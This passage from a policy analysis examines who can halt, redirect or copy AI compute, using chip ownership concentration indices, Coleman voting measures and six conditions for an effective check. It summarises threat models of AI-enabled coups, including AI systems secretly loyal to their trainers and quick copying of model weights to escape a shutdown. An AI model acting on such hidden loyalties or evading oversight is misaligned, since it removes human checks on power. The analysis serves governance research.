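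Reiners also reported that when the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the AI supply chain, its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, made guaranteed access to American chips and models the top request and did not get even an informal promise. This casts some doubt on the idea that the threat is empty, because a government that would never use the switch would give up little by promising not to. But such a government might refuse for other reasons, such as wanting to be free to react to the next jailbreak.

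Each use of the switch would probably weaken the next threat, because customers would prepare for it. Reiners expected Chinese models with public weights, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, to appeal to Europeans because nobody can recall them. If such backups cut Europe's loss from 100 to 40, a threat that worked at p = 0.3 would need p above 0.75 to win the same concession.

### Leverage from hosting other people's compute

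A country can also have a veto because the machines are on its soil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggested that a country hosting a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the influence that members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, have over energy. They thought even a single-digit percentage share would probably be enough to inflict real costs, if the country "can credibly" take it offline.

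The loss could be large. Suppose a country hosts 5% of the world's AI compute, including 20% of one developer's. The government orders the sites to close at once, and the developer needs 120 days to find replacements. By the loss formula, it loses the equivalent of 24 days of its total compute (20% of 120 days). It might need longer in a tight market, where other providers' chips would already be in use. The country has much more leverage over that developer than over the world as a whole.

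The harder condition to meet is that the threat be credible. Oil exporters that cut production can earn more on each barrel they still sell, and they can sell the rest later. A government that closes foreign-owned data centers loses tax revenue, gains nothing from the resulting shortage unless it owns other compute, and cannot recover the lost computing time. Developers would also be reluctant to build there again. The threat is most believable when the government is in a serious conflict or threatens only a short or partial closure.

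Hosts may do better with modest demands. Phillips-Robins and colleagues noted that a host can require cloud companies to work with local partners, keep certain data in the country and pay taxes. These demands harm the companies much less than losing a site would, so even a small chance of closure could be enough to make them comply. A host would find it much harder to get a developer's weights by threatening to close one of its ten sites, because losing a tenth of its compute would be better for the developer than losing control of its whole model.

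### What a seizer still needs from others

Now suppose someone skips the threats and takes over the machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues gave the example of a data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya, which would remain largely foreign-operated and reliant on foreign hardware. If the host government seized such a site, it would have the building and the chips, but the suppliers could begin to refuse their help. Their refusals would take effect at different speeds. The timings below are rough judgments for a large site with a few days of backup power:

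| What the seizer needs | Who could withhold it | When the seizer would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | The operator's employees | Within days, as faults build up |
| Power and fuel | The utility and fuel suppliers | Within days |
| Software updates and security fixes | The chip vendor and software companies | Within months |
| Replacement chips and parts | The chip vendor | Over years |
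| Newer versions of the model | The developer | Within months, as competitors improve |

The vendor's refusal to supply parts would have the slowest effect. If one chip in 200 failed each month, as assumed earlier, the site would lose about 6% of its chips in a year, provided someone could route work around the failures. The site would probably suffer from a lack of skilled people before a lack of chips.

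Withholding new models also works slowly. In the Pentagon case, the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after blacklisting Anthropic, its developer. According to Anthropic, the deployed copy would not degrade during that time, but judging by Katsas's remark, a model only three months old may already be well behind.

Suppliers' vetoes defeat a seizure if the seizer needs the site for longer than the site can run without any one of the suppliers that refuse. A seizer that wanted 90 days to train a model would fail if the utility cut the power and the fuel ran out after two days, but one that needed 12 hours for a hacking operation would finish before the fuel ran out.

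Suppliers could also threaten to stop helping unless the seizer met their demands, but they would have trouble getting the machines back this way. If the site is worth 100 to the seizer, the seizer loses 100 whether the site is halted or handed back. Even a certain halt would give it no reason to comply, unless it feared some further punishment, so the suppliers might have to stop the site and leave it idle. They have a better chance with a smaller demand. If they asked the seizer to admit inspectors or stop a particular use, and this reduced the site's value to the seizer by 20, they would succeed once the chance of a halt exceeded 0.2.

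Several circumstances weaken these vetoes further:

- **The seizer can compel the suppliers.** A US government acting under the Defense Production Act could order many of them to keep delivering.
- **The suppliers don't know.** An operator that quietly moved the machines to its own work would still use about the same amount of power, so the utility would notice nothing.
- **Refusing costs a supplier too much.** A small maintenance firm with one large customer may keep working for whoever pays.

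The vetoes are weakest when the seizer copies the model, since shutting down the site doesn't stop a copy running elsewhere. Sending out a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 37 minutes on a 10-gigabit connection, less time than most suppliers would need to learn of the seizure and agree on a response.

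## Count the powers that are independent

Suppose six suppliers could each shut down a seized data center. They are six separate obstacles to the seizer only if each decides for itself. If one company owns two of them, there are five decision makers, and if one government can give orders to all six, there may be only one. An analyst therefore needs to count decision makers, which takes some voting theory and a measure of concentration.

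### Coleman's three measures

*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) measures how much power a voting body's rules give to its members and to the body as a whole. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) restates the measures from a 1971 version of that work.

Suppose a body has n members, who each vote for or against an action. They can divide in 2ⁿ ways. A winning group is a set of supporters that is large enough, under the body's rules, to carry the action. Let w be the number of possible winning groups, and let h be the number that one member tips, meaning the groups that win with that member and lose without it. Then:

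- The power of the group to act is **A = w / 2ⁿ**.
- A member's power to prevent action is **P = h / w**.
- A member's power to initiate action is **I = h / (2ⁿ − w)**.

In a committee of three that decides by majority, the members can vote yes or no in eight combinations. Four of these pass a motion (the three with two yes votes and the one with three), so A is 1/2. Each member's yes vote is decisive in the two combinations where it is one of exactly two, so P and I are both 2/4.

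If every division of votes is equally likely, P is the chance that a member could have defeated a successful action by withdrawing from it, and I is the chance that a member could have rescued a failed action by joining it. Both formulas have h as the numerator, so P and I are equal when half the possible groups win. A stricter rule reduces the number of winning groups, which makes a member's P larger than its I.

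At the International Monetary Fund, for example, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has more than 15%, so its P is 1, but Leech calculated that its power to initiate such decisions is close to zero. In 1943, John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the fund, objected that the 80% rule the Americans then wanted would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them.

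### Six suppliers and one site

Suppose a site needs an electric utility, a water supplier, a landlord who owns only the building, a network carrier, a firm that maintains the cooling system and an operator. This list leaves out the chip vendor, whose refusal would take months or years to matter. The site can run only if all six keep supplying it, so only one of the 64 possible groups, the one with all six, can keep it running, and any member can stop it by withdrawing.

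Stopping the site is a separate action with the opposite rule, since any one of the six can do it. All 63 non-empty groups of the six can therefore stop it.

| | Keep the site running | Stop the site |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | All six | Any one |
| Winning groups (w) | 1 | 63 |
| Groups that one party tips (h) | 1 | 1 |
| Power of the group to act (A) | 1/64 | 63/64 |
| Each party's power to prevent action (P) | 1 | 1/63 |
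| Each party's power to initiate action (I) | 1/63 | 1 |

Any party can stop the site alone, but it can rarely prevent a stop. It can keep the site open by changing its own vote only if it was the only one voting to stop. In the other 62 cases where the site stops, another party would have stopped it anyway. Leech gives the example of a fire alarm, which any one person in a building can set off.

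With twelve suppliers instead of six, each would still have a P of 1 for keeping the site running, but its I would fall from 1/63 to 1/4,095. Coleman found a similar effect in the United Nations Security Council, where the original rules left the council almost unable to act and enlargement reduced its power to act even further.

### What the scores leave out

The utility and the operator have identical scores in both columns, although only the operator chooses what runs on the chips. Coleman's measures cover who could carry or defeat a proposed action, but not who gets to propose it. At a data center, being able to propose the action is most of what commandeering requires, because the operator can replace the tenant's jobs with its own without asking anyone.

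The formulas also treat every division of votes as equally likely. Leech defends this as a description of members' rights, not their behavior, since each is free to vote either way. Coleman cautioned that an analysis of the rules alone can't predict behavior. If the data center's six suppliers decided by tossing coins, the site would run 1 time in 64. Real suppliers continue by default, because their contracts, billing systems and equipment keep running until someone intervenes. If each had a 99.9% chance of continuing through a given month, all six would do so 99.4% of the time.

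This default helps an operator that redirects the hardware. Electricity, water and network service continue unless one of the other five notices the change and objects, so the operator's power to initiate is close to 1. It would be 1/63, the I in the table, if the other five had to consent to each new use.

The remedy is to tally halting, redirecting and copying separately, still counting only what a party can do without a new agreement. For the six suppliers, the tallies would be:

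| Ability | Who has it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | All six | 6 |
| Redirecting the hardware | The operator | 1 |
| Copying the weights | The operator, if it can read them | 0 or 1 |

Directing the running model would have the same entry here as copying, although the operator might be able to do one and not the other. The tenant has its own powers over its model, but it isn't counted in these tallies because the six are its suppliers.

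Parties that answer to the same person should count once. If the operator bought the landlord and the cooling firm, the number of independent parties able to halt the compute would fall from six to four, and the number able to redirect it would stay at one. At Colossus 1, someone who counted the chips' owner, the operator and the cloud platform separately would apparently be counting SpaceX three times.

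### A measure of concentration

The tallies count a holder with 1% of the compute the same as a holder with 40%. Economists who study competition deal with this by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. The sum is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI).

Suppose five companies hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of some body of compute:

**HHI = 30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250**

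A single holder would score 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of holders, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score. Here it is about 4.4, a little under five because the shares are unequal.

If one government can order all five companies to do something, it controls 100% for that action, so the index is 10,000 and the effective number is one. If it can't order the company with 10%, the index is 90² + 10², or 8,200, and the effective number is 1.2.

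Each of the five companies can still use its own share of the compute without asking the government, even if the government can give it orders. The effective number of one means that a single decision could direct all five shares, provided the companies obeyed.

The effective number can also differ between the tallies. A government might have clear authority to make all five companies shut down but much weaker authority to make them run its work, as the analysis of the Defense Production Act suggests for the United States. The effective number would then be one for halting and between one and 4.4 for redirecting.

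A party's ability to copy what runs on AI compute doesn't depend on how much compute it owns, so counting the parties with access is a better guide to copying than comparing their shares. For copying, a high count is a bad sign.

### Who owns AI compute

The five American companies that own about 71% of the world's AI compute hold very unequal amounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google holds about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing different chips by how many simple calculations they can do per second. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported Epoch AI's figures for the other companies. The percentages below are based on a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, calculated from Google's share.

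| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% | 25 |

The squares of the five companies' shares add up to about 1,240. The remaining 29% belongs to many other owners, and if none of them is bigger than Oracle, they add at most about 140. The index is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, and the effective number of owners is between seven and eight. Ownership is more dispersed than "five companies own 71%" suggests, because the index gives some weight to the other owners.

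Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips without applying strict legal or financial criteria. Outside investors may own part of a cluster that appears under a technology company's name, and a lender may hold the chips as collateral. When a developer rents chips, the estimates credit them to the cloud company.

The owner isn't always the operator, either. Meta rents computing from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents from smaller cloud companies and resells the capacity to its own customers. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 57% of the capacity in hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud and internet companies run. Even if the three were the same size, they would add 1,083 points to the index, so there are at most about nine effective operators. The 57% covers all kinds of computing,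 not only AI, but it is close to the 55% of AI compute that the same three companies own.

The developers who use the compute form another group again. Epoch AI put the five leading ones at these levels in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
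| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

These shares are close to the made-up ones in the earlier example, and they give an index of about 2,220, or 4.5 effective developers. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which could be using from 1 million to 2.5 million. At the top of that range, the effective number would fall only to 4.1.

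The number would be much higher if it covered everyone who uses AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest does work such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements, or serves other cloud customers. An index for leading developers helps show who could train the most advanced models. The remaining chips also matter, because whoever commands them could use some of them for such training.

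### Several holders under one government

The five largest owners and the parent companies of all five developers have their headquarters in the United States. If all the compute owned by one country's companies counts as a single holding in the index, the American holding is at least 71%. Companies in China own just over 5%, by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of the other 24% belongs to American firms such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, but its full distribution by country is unclear.

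If the other 24% were spread thinly over many countries, the index would be about 5,070 and the effective number of governments would be 2.0. If all of it were American, the index would be about 9,050 and the effective number would be 1.1. So the effective number falls from seven or eight when counting owners to between one and two when counting governments.

This counts the governments that might be able to give orders, and it would overstate their power if companies refused or courts intervened. It is also a poor measure of the Chinese government's control, because Epoch AI's category for China covers any company based there, state-owned or not.

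Owners can share a supplier as well as a government. Nvidia made most of the AI compute that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own, so Nvidia could slow the growth of all four. Google depends less on Nvidia because its own chips, TPUs, provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

Location creates the same problem for halting. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) found that 20 states or metropolitan areas hold 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity, including 17% in Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing. Ten data centers in Fairfax County might have ten owners, but the 2024 line failure there showed that they can all lose grid power at once.

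### Where the compute stands

Two thirds to three quarters of new AI compute has gone to the United States, according to most recent estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China, including the chips China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at less than 5%. If the 18% outside the United States and China were spread over many countries, the effective number of host countries would be 1.9.

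The American share seems to be rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, put it at 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. Shares also depend on the unit. In the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% by performance, since it relies more on weaker chips.

China's 10% share by location is about double its companies' share by ownership. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap, because the ownership estimate leaves out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would add about three percentage points to China's share. The location and ownership estimates also cover different periods, and neither figure for China includes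 the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Location, nationality and control

Under what Richardson and colleagues call the territorial and nationality principles, a government can claim authority over a data center on its soil or one that its own companies run. To estimate how far American claims reach, they took the estimated 54% of the world's data center capacity that stands in the United States and added the 48% of the rest, by value, that American companies operate:

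**0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76**

The US government might have some legal claim on about 76% of the world's computing capacity. The estimate becomes 80% if the calculation uses the 56% share that American companies had of the projects designed for AI.

These numbers could be too high or too low. No operator was known for 36% of the value outside the United States. If American companies operated about 75% of that part, as they did of the rest, the total would rise from 76% to nearly 89%. But the researchers had little information on projects in China, which are less likely to have American operators, so 76% could be too high. Their data also stops in the third quarter of 2024.

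A newer figure for where AI compute is located changes the answer only a little. If 72% is in the United States, 10% is in China, and American companies operate 56% of the other 18%, then the total in the United States or run by American companies elsewhere is 82%.

Governments' legal claims overlap, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. A data center in Germany with an American operator counts toward Germany's share by location and toward the American share by nationality. The concentration index only works on shares of a single whole, so an analyst should calculate it separately for location and for nationality, as above, and report legal reach as a plain percentage for each government.

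Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to data center capacity. They also count the elements a country's companies supply separately from those produced or operated on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of those is produced or operated in Switzerland. Companies headquartered in Vietnam supply one element, while four are produced or operated in Vietnam. They stress that neither kind of link establishes government control.

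The counts for the two largest countries look like this:

| Basis of the count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's headquarters, end of 2025 | At least 71% of AI compute | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Location, compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of AI compute | About 10% |
| Location or operator's nationality | About 76% of all data center capacity | No estimate |
| Control in practice | No estimate | No estimate |

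The last row is the hardest to fill in. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which comes from jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. In Richardson and colleagues' data, domestic companies were the confirmed operators of only 11% of the value outside the United States, so many governments would have to go through a foreign company to change what a data center they host does.

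The German government could send inspectors to the data center in Germany, order the utility to cut its power or arrest an employee, but it would struggle to run its own work on the machines unless the operator's staff cooperated. The US government could not send anyone to the site, but it could give an order to the operator's headquarters, where staff might be able to log in and carry it out the same day. Germany's claim is therefore more useful for stopping the machines, and the US claim is more useful for redirecting them or accessing their data. If German law forbade what the US government ordered, the operator would have to break one country's law, and the result would depend on which government could punish it more.

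## Judge whether the powers to halt are a real check

A veto over AI compute restrains misuse only if its holder would find out about the misuse and act in time. Misuse here means any use that a check ought to prevent, such as a hacking campaign, an illegal training run or an attempt by a few people to take over a government. The German government, for example, could cut the power to an American-run data center on its soil, but it would first have to know that something was wrong inside.

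### Six conditions

A party that can stop the compute is a real check on a particular misuser if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It learns of the misuse.
2. It is willing to act, even if a halt costs it money and harms other people who rely on the site.
3. It can act before the misuser has finished.
4. It doesn't depend on the misuser, for instance for revenue or information.
5. It doesn't answer to the same person or government as the misuser.
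6. The misuser can't get around the halt with other compute or a copy of the model.

An analyst has to go through the conditions again for each possible misuser. SpaceX's veto at Colossus 1 might be a check on Anthropic, but not on SpaceX itself. Any check on Anthropic is weakened because Anthropic apparently provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A supplier has to meet all six conditions. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 26% chance of meeting them all (0.8⁶).

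Adding more holders who are each unlikely to stop the misuse helps only a little. Ten suppliers with a 1% chance each would together stop it about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), far less often than one operator with a 50% chance. The 10% is optimistic because it assumes that the suppliers fail for unrelated reasons, whereas a misuser who has already copied the model to another country has escaped all ten at once.

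### Why most suppliers would never find out

The utility knows how much electricity a site uses, but that is a poor guide to what the site is doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's demands on power systems, describes training as a large industrial load that is fairly steady when measured by the hour, with thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Serving a model to users takes a comparable amount of power, so the total on the bill doesn't show whether a site is training or serving.

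A faster meter could detect AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates one that takes at least two readings a second. In each step of training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the site's demand rises and falls about once a second. The method tracks that rhythm as it drifts. When the simulated operator didn't try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Round-the-clock monitoring would produce 288 recordings a day, so a utility that reacted to every alarm would respond to about three false ones daily.

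All the data came from a model of a data center, and the method detects a rhythm that other kinds of computing can share. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, had already pointed out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Even with a perfect meter, the utility wouldn't know what the computing was for. Training a model to design medicines could produce the same rhythm as training one to hack into hospitals, and someone who misuses an existing model doesn't need to train anything.

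Network carriers know a little more. Encryption hides the content of their customers' traffic, but *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching encrypted traffic between a person and an AI model can often tell whether the conversation is about a chosen topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found a similar leak when several AI agents work on a task together. But a topic is weak evidence of misuse, since someone asking how to break into a server may be responsible for protecting it. A carrier would also have to analyze everyone's conversations to find the few that mattered, which would be mass surveillance and therefore a misuse itself.

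Landlords, lenders and water suppliers know less than either. Any of these parties could hear about the misuse from a victim, a whistleblower or a regulator, but the check would then depend on the informant, and the supplier would mostly be carrying out someone else's decision. Even if a utility were warned, legal delays and backup generators would still make a power cut slow to take effect.

### The case that AI power is checked

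People who think AI power is usefully checked argue that anyone who runs AI at scale constantly needs other people's cooperation, so the check can work even if some suppliers aren't watching. Unlike a general who seizes an arsenal and then has the weapons, someone who seizes a cluster must keep electricity, cooling, repairs and network service coming for as long as the work lasts. A project big enough to threaten a whole country might occupy several very large sites for months, at addresses officials already know. Thousands of employees at dozens of firms and agencies would have time to notice, leak, resign or refuse.

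Cloud providers are the suppliers most likely to notice. Heim and colleagues proposed that governments regulate AI developers through them, much as governments use banks to catch money laundering. Providers would secure models against theft, record who uses how much compute, verify what large customers say they are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules.

Much of this is close to what compute providers already do, and Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible". When they wrote in 2024, a provider could not cut off one dangerous model and leave the rest of the customer's work alone, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data.

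Later proposals fill in the details. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a cloud provider works out each customer's total compute with this formula:

**Compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips**

A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses them at 40% of their peak for 30 days performs about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can calculate this total without knowing anything about the model.

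The proposal has providers report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. A 30-day training run could end months before an official read about it. Ansari describes a faster scheme that earlier researchers proposed. The provider would add up chip-hours as the customer used them and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, so it could ask questions during the run.

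Thresholds like the EU's apply to training, but people can also do harm with a finished model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

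The cloud providers' records also leave out machines that a company owns, and a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others or move to a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues recognized these problems and called for standard reports across providers and for other countries to adopt the scheme. But in January 2025 the United States revoked the executive order they had used as their case study.

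Privacy is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring cloud customers' activity at the required scale would be legal or commercially viable. A provider could instead look for unusually heavy use of computing, but the paper suggests that a misuser's total use probably would not stand out.

### The case that it is concentrated anyway

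A misuser may need only a few chips, or many chips only briefly, so a power to halt may fail as a check if its holder doesn't look closely or acts slowly. Suppose a job takes 500,000 chip-hours and the misuser controls Colossus 1, which has 220,000 chips. On 1% of the chips, the job takes about nine and a half days, and no supplier would notice so small a change. On half of them, it takes about four and a half hours. The tenant would certainly notice, but the job could finish before a utility had begun its legal review.

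Better AI makes this worse. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, argues that as models with similar hacking ability spread, fewer people will be needed to cause serious political disruption. A group wouldn't have to overpower a government if it could disable the right systems at the right moment. The post also predicts that rival developers will catch up with Anthropic quickly, which would make a monopoly by one company less likely but misuse by small groups more likely.

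Vetoes also depend on people who might refuse, and AI could replace those people. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career adviser 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of projects that large have to persuade their workers that the work is at least tolerable. A leader with an AI workforce would have far fewer people to persuade. 80,000 Hours argues that this could undermine today's checks and balances, which were designed for a world that runs on human labor.

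*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, makes this argument about seizures of power. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. AI systems that obey one official instead of the law, or that are secretly loyal to whoever trained them, would remove that need.

The same argument applies to data centers. If AI agents could find faults and shift jobs to working machines, a shortage of skilled staff would be less of a problem for someone who seized one, although people would still have to replace broken parts by hand.

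A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters who rely on AI systems instead of people have to trust those systems to hand over power afterward, and have few humans left to control them. The model might also refuse to help, though a plotter with the weights could retrain it.

Power may also concentrate without any event that would make a supplier act. In an interview that Qureshi published, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar said that gradual changes, such as growing inequality and the public's declining ability to understand what is happening, could be as dangerous as a coup. Every contract along the way might be lawful, so a utility might have no clear point at which to refuse supply.

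Finally, a halt harms everyone who uses the site. If someone were misusing 1% of a 300-megawatt data center that earned $20 million a day, a power cut would stop about $19.8 million of legitimate work a day. Whoever could order the halt would also rarely be certain that misuse was happening. Heim and colleagues reported that software had identified types of AI workload with 95% accuracy in research settings, but warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice.

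Suppose a detector of illegal training runs is right 95% of the time for both legal and illegal jobs, and that 100 of 100,000 large jobs are illegal. It would flag 95 illegal jobs and 4,995 legal ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A provider that halted a job on the alarm alone would do more good than harm only if an illegal run were over 50 times as harmful as stopping a legal one. Questioning the customer first would make a mistaken halt less likely, but would also give the customer more time before any halt.

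Holders of a veto are more likely to use a narrow one, like the June 2026 directive against two models, than one that stops a whole site. But usually only the operator, the developer, or a government that can give them orders can tell one customer's job or one model from another and stop only that one. Suppliers that could never take over the machines are the least able to tell when to stop them. The parties that can use a narrow veto are mostly the same few that could commandeer the compute.

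The argument that AI power is checked and the argument that it is concentrated differ mostly over how much compute, time and human help a dangerous project needs. The first seems stronger for training a leading model from scratch or serving one to millions of people, because such a project is large, slow and hard to move. The second seems stronger for a few people using an existing model for a few days, and better models will probably increase what a few people can do.

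### When there are too many vetoes

Even if some vetoes restrain misuse, having many of them also makes change harder when nobody is misusing anything. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995), a study of governments, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. It argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each body become more united.

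Vetoes of this kind protect whatever is already happening. Before a data center is built, a single official can keep the site empty, as New Mexico's land official may do for years by refusing a pipeline. Once the data center is running, vetoes make it harder to stop. A law for disconnecting dangerous data centers quickly would normally need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so a country with many veto players may be slow to build both AI and the means of stopping it.

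Legal scholars call the economic version of this problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because too many parties can keep others out. Heller (1998) used the idea to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty after the Soviet Union collapsed, while kiosks on the street outside were full of goods. Too many parties held rights to exclude others from each shop. The opposite happens in a commons, such as an open pasture, which people overuse because nobody can keep the others out.

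This can happen even when nobody wants the resource to stand idle. Suppose customers would use 100 units of compute at a site if its suppliers charged only their costs, and one unit less for every dollar per unit that the suppliers together add to those costs. If the others add S in total, a supplier that adds p makes a profit of p × (100 − S − p), which is highest when p is (100 − S)/2. When all n suppliers choose their markups this way, each adds 100/(n + 1).

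| Suppliers with a veto | Each one's fee | Total fee | Units used | Suppliers' total income from fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $33 | $67 | 33 | $2,222 |
| 6 | $14 | $86 | 14 | $1,224 |

Customers use less than a third as much with six suppliers as with one, and the six suppliers together earn less than half as much. When one supplier raises its fee, some customers leave, but the other five suppliers bear most of the loss.

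A supplier could also use its veto for extortion. If a project would be worth $100 million to its developer after all other costs, and five of six suppliers have signed, the sixth could demand almost all of that unless the developer can find a substitute.

AI compute doesn't fit this model very well. Regulated utilities usually have to serve customers at approved rates, long contracts fix many other prices, and a developer can often choose another site. The United States also receives most of the world's new AI compute, despite its disputes over pipelines and permits. That evidence isn't conclusive, because underuse is hard to detect. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, in *The Wealth of the Commons*, gives the example of drug research blocked by patent owners, where nobody hears about the cures that companies abandon. Counts of compute similarly leave out data centers that were never built.

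People usually fix an anticommons by gathering the rights under one owner, a process Heller warned can be "brutal and slow". A rich technology company can do this by designing its own chips, building its own data centers and generating its own power. Each step removes an outside party that could have refused, and smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Adding vetoes to disperse power over AI could therefore leave fewer and larger companies in control, with fewer outsiders able to stop them.

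### Four arrangements

The conditions give quite different results for four simplified arrangements. Real cases will usually mix them.

| Arrangement | Who might still stop misuse | Condition most likely to fail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm owns its chips, cloud, model and power | Its government and its own staff | Outsiders learn of the misuse | Weak check on the firm |
| A developer rents from several clouds | The clouds, if they share information | The developer can't use other compute | Fair for large projects, weak for small ones |
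| One government can order every party | The government, or courts and staff who defy it | The holders answer to someone else | Strong check on companies, very weak on the government |
| The site is in a foreign state | The host government and the operator's home government | The holder learns in time | Fair for long projects, weak for short ones |

**A firm that owns everything.** A firm that owned its chips and data centers and generated its own power would have no utility, landlord or cloud provider to refuse it. Google comes closest among the leading developers, though it still depends on outside suppliers. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties of cloud providers to cover companies that use their own compute, so that a firm couldn't avoid them by saying it had no customers. But the firm would then be keeping records on itself, and a dishonest firm could falsify them. Its employees are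 the people most likely to know about misuse, but they depend on the firm for their pay, and AI may gradually replace them. The government could stop the firm within hours, but only if it knew what to stop. A law that protected whistleblowers or let inspectors in would therefore probably do more than adding another supplier able to cut the firm off.

**Renting from several clouds.** Suppose a developer divides its work equally among four clouds, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing misuse. The chance that at least one notices is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If the clouds don't share what they notice, they could stop all of the work only if all four notice, and the chance of that is less than 1% (0.3⁴). If the one that notices tells the others, or tells a regulator that can order all of them to act, the chance that all of the work could be stopped rises to 76%. Sharing information therefore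 matters far more here than adding a fifth cloud. Without sharing, the first cloud to refuse would remove a quarter of the compute, and the developer could replace that elsewhere or finish more slowly on the rest.

A very large training run is harder to move, so a single provider's refusal could delay it for months. Spare capacity protects an honest developer from a hostile provider, but it also lets a dishonest developer get around a conscientious one.

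**One government over everyone** is the best of the four arrangements for stopping a private company, because one decision reaches every supplier and the company can't switch to another one within the country. It is the worst for stopping the government, which could give every supplier the same order. Only people and institutions that don't take the government's orders could still check it.

In the Pentagon dispute, a judge blocked the wider measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is quick for a court, and probably quick enough to interrupt a months-long training project, but much too slow to stop anything that takes a weekend. A court also has to find a legal fault before it can step in, and Anthropic's other challenge failed.

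A government can also come to depend on the company it oversees. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the United States puts all AI development under a council of nine, on which one company holds three seats. That company also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the president drops the idea. The president still has a veto but relies on the company's systems to decide whether to use it.

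Suppose an American company runs a data center in Kenya. The Kenyan and US governments don't answer to each other, so their vetoes are independent, while those of two American suppliers might not be. Kenya can enter the building but would struggle to learn what the machines are doing. The United States can act only through the company's headquarters.

The check works differently for each possible misuser:

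- If a customer is the misuser, the American operator is the party most likely to notice, and either government could order it to act.
- If the US government is redirecting the machines through the operator, Kenya could cut the power, but it might never find out.
- If Kenya seizes the site, the operator will know at once. Refusals by the operator and other suppliers would probably defeat a project that needed the machines for months, unless Kenya had its own experts or another country supplied them. They would not recall a model that Kenya had already copied.

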